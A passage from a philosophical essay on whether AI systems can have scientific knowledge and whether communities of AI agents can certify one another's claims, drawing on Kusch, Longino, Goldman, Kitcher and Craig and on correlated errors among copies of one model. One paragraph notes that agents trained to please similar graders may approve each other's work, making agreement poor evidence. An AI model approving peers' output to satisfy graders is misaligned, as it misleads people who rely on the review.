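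Reductionists and non-reductionists can both accept that an AI system knows a result it found through its own experiments, if the experiments were good, because their dispute is about testimony and the system did not learn the result from anybody. It did rely on books and papers for its methods, so a strict reductionist will ask whether it had any first-hand evidence that those methods work. Unlike a model with only text, the system could get such evidence by testing the methods on compounds it had already measured.

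Kusch seems committed to denying that the system knew on Saturday, unless people later credit it with having known. But if the laboratory burned down on Sunday, nobody would ever credit the system, so whether it had known on Saturday would apparently depend on the fire. Koons can say that the system knew, because everyone ought to accept a result that meets standards scientists already share.

Longino would probably say that the system had a promising result that had not yet faced criticism. She would have a better reason to say so here than in Mendel's case, because people do not yet know which assumptions such systems tend to overlook. Goldman and Kitcher would ask how often the system's methods give correct results. If one in fifty of its confirmed results turned out to be wrong, it would be about as reliable as Crusoe with an independent checker, and it would be hard to deny the system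 knowledge only because it was a machine working alone.

On Craig's account, the question is whether the system could have been a good informant on Saturday. It had the answer and could have explained it to anyone who asked, but an inquirer would also need some way to recognise that the system was likely to be right. A system with a long record of successful experiments meets this requirement better than a new one, even if their results are equally accurate.

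The result was not yet public knowledge on any of these views. On Monday the staff will need their own reasons to believe it. Those will be much easier to get if the system kept its measurements and samples, because the staff can then repeat the test.

### Communities of AI agents

If certification makes a claim knowledge, perhaps AI systems could certify one another's claims. Companies already run teams of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of these agents review the others' work. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call a system an epistemic agent if it pursues goals such as discovery without sustained human input and shapes what others believe. They leave open whether such a system has justified beliefs. They expect these agents to work as scientists, journalists and archivists, and warn that people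 may stop reviewing what the agents produce.

Two AI agents can exchange the same words as Kusch's two drivers, who agreed that the bridge was closed. But the drivers also committed themselves to standing by the claim, and Sparrow and Flenady would deny that AI agents can do this. A defender of Kusch might answer that the agents need only keep records of what they have accepted, act on those records and penalise agents that don't. In that case, a thousand copies of one model could certify anything they were all disposed to say.

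Longino's account does better here, at least in its aim. Her four conditions are meant to ensure criticism from members who do not share the same assumptions. A thousand copies of one AI system could meet all four and still lack such criticism.

Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of every 100 errors. Three such reviewers who err independently would together miss fewer than one. Now suppose all three are copies of one model, and every copy misses the same ten errors, while its other ten misses depend on chance. Together the three copies still miss about ten errors, and a thousand copies would miss the same ten. One copy and a quite different reviewer, who also misses 20 but independently, would together miss only four.

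The proportion of shared errors in this example is invented. Copies can use different instruments, search different records or start from different instructions. If two copies measure the same compound with different equipment, a faulty instrument is unlikely to mislead both, but they may still misinterpret the measurements in the same way. Models from different companies are not fully independent either, since they learn from much of the same text. Human scientists who share textbooks and teachers have a similar problem.

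Training can give agents another shared weakness. If they have all learned to please similar graders, a reviewing agent may approve of the kind of work that the others have learned to produce. Their agreement would then be poor evidence of truth. It may also be easy to reach, judging by the groups of language models in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*.

Outsiders may not notice how few sources such agreement has. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9 per cent of recent American news articles. If one model gives ten newspapers the same false date for a bridge, a reader will see ten reports that appear to confirm each other. A later model might then learn the date from all ten.

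A varied group of agents that tests its claims against the world could avoid many of these problems. Its members might use models trained in different ways, repeat experiments with different equipment, and reward whoever finds a mistake. Goldman and Kitcher could then regard its agreement as good evidence, because the agents would be less likely to agree on something false. People who could not follow the agents' reasoning could still judge them, as they judge astronomers, by whether their predictions came true.
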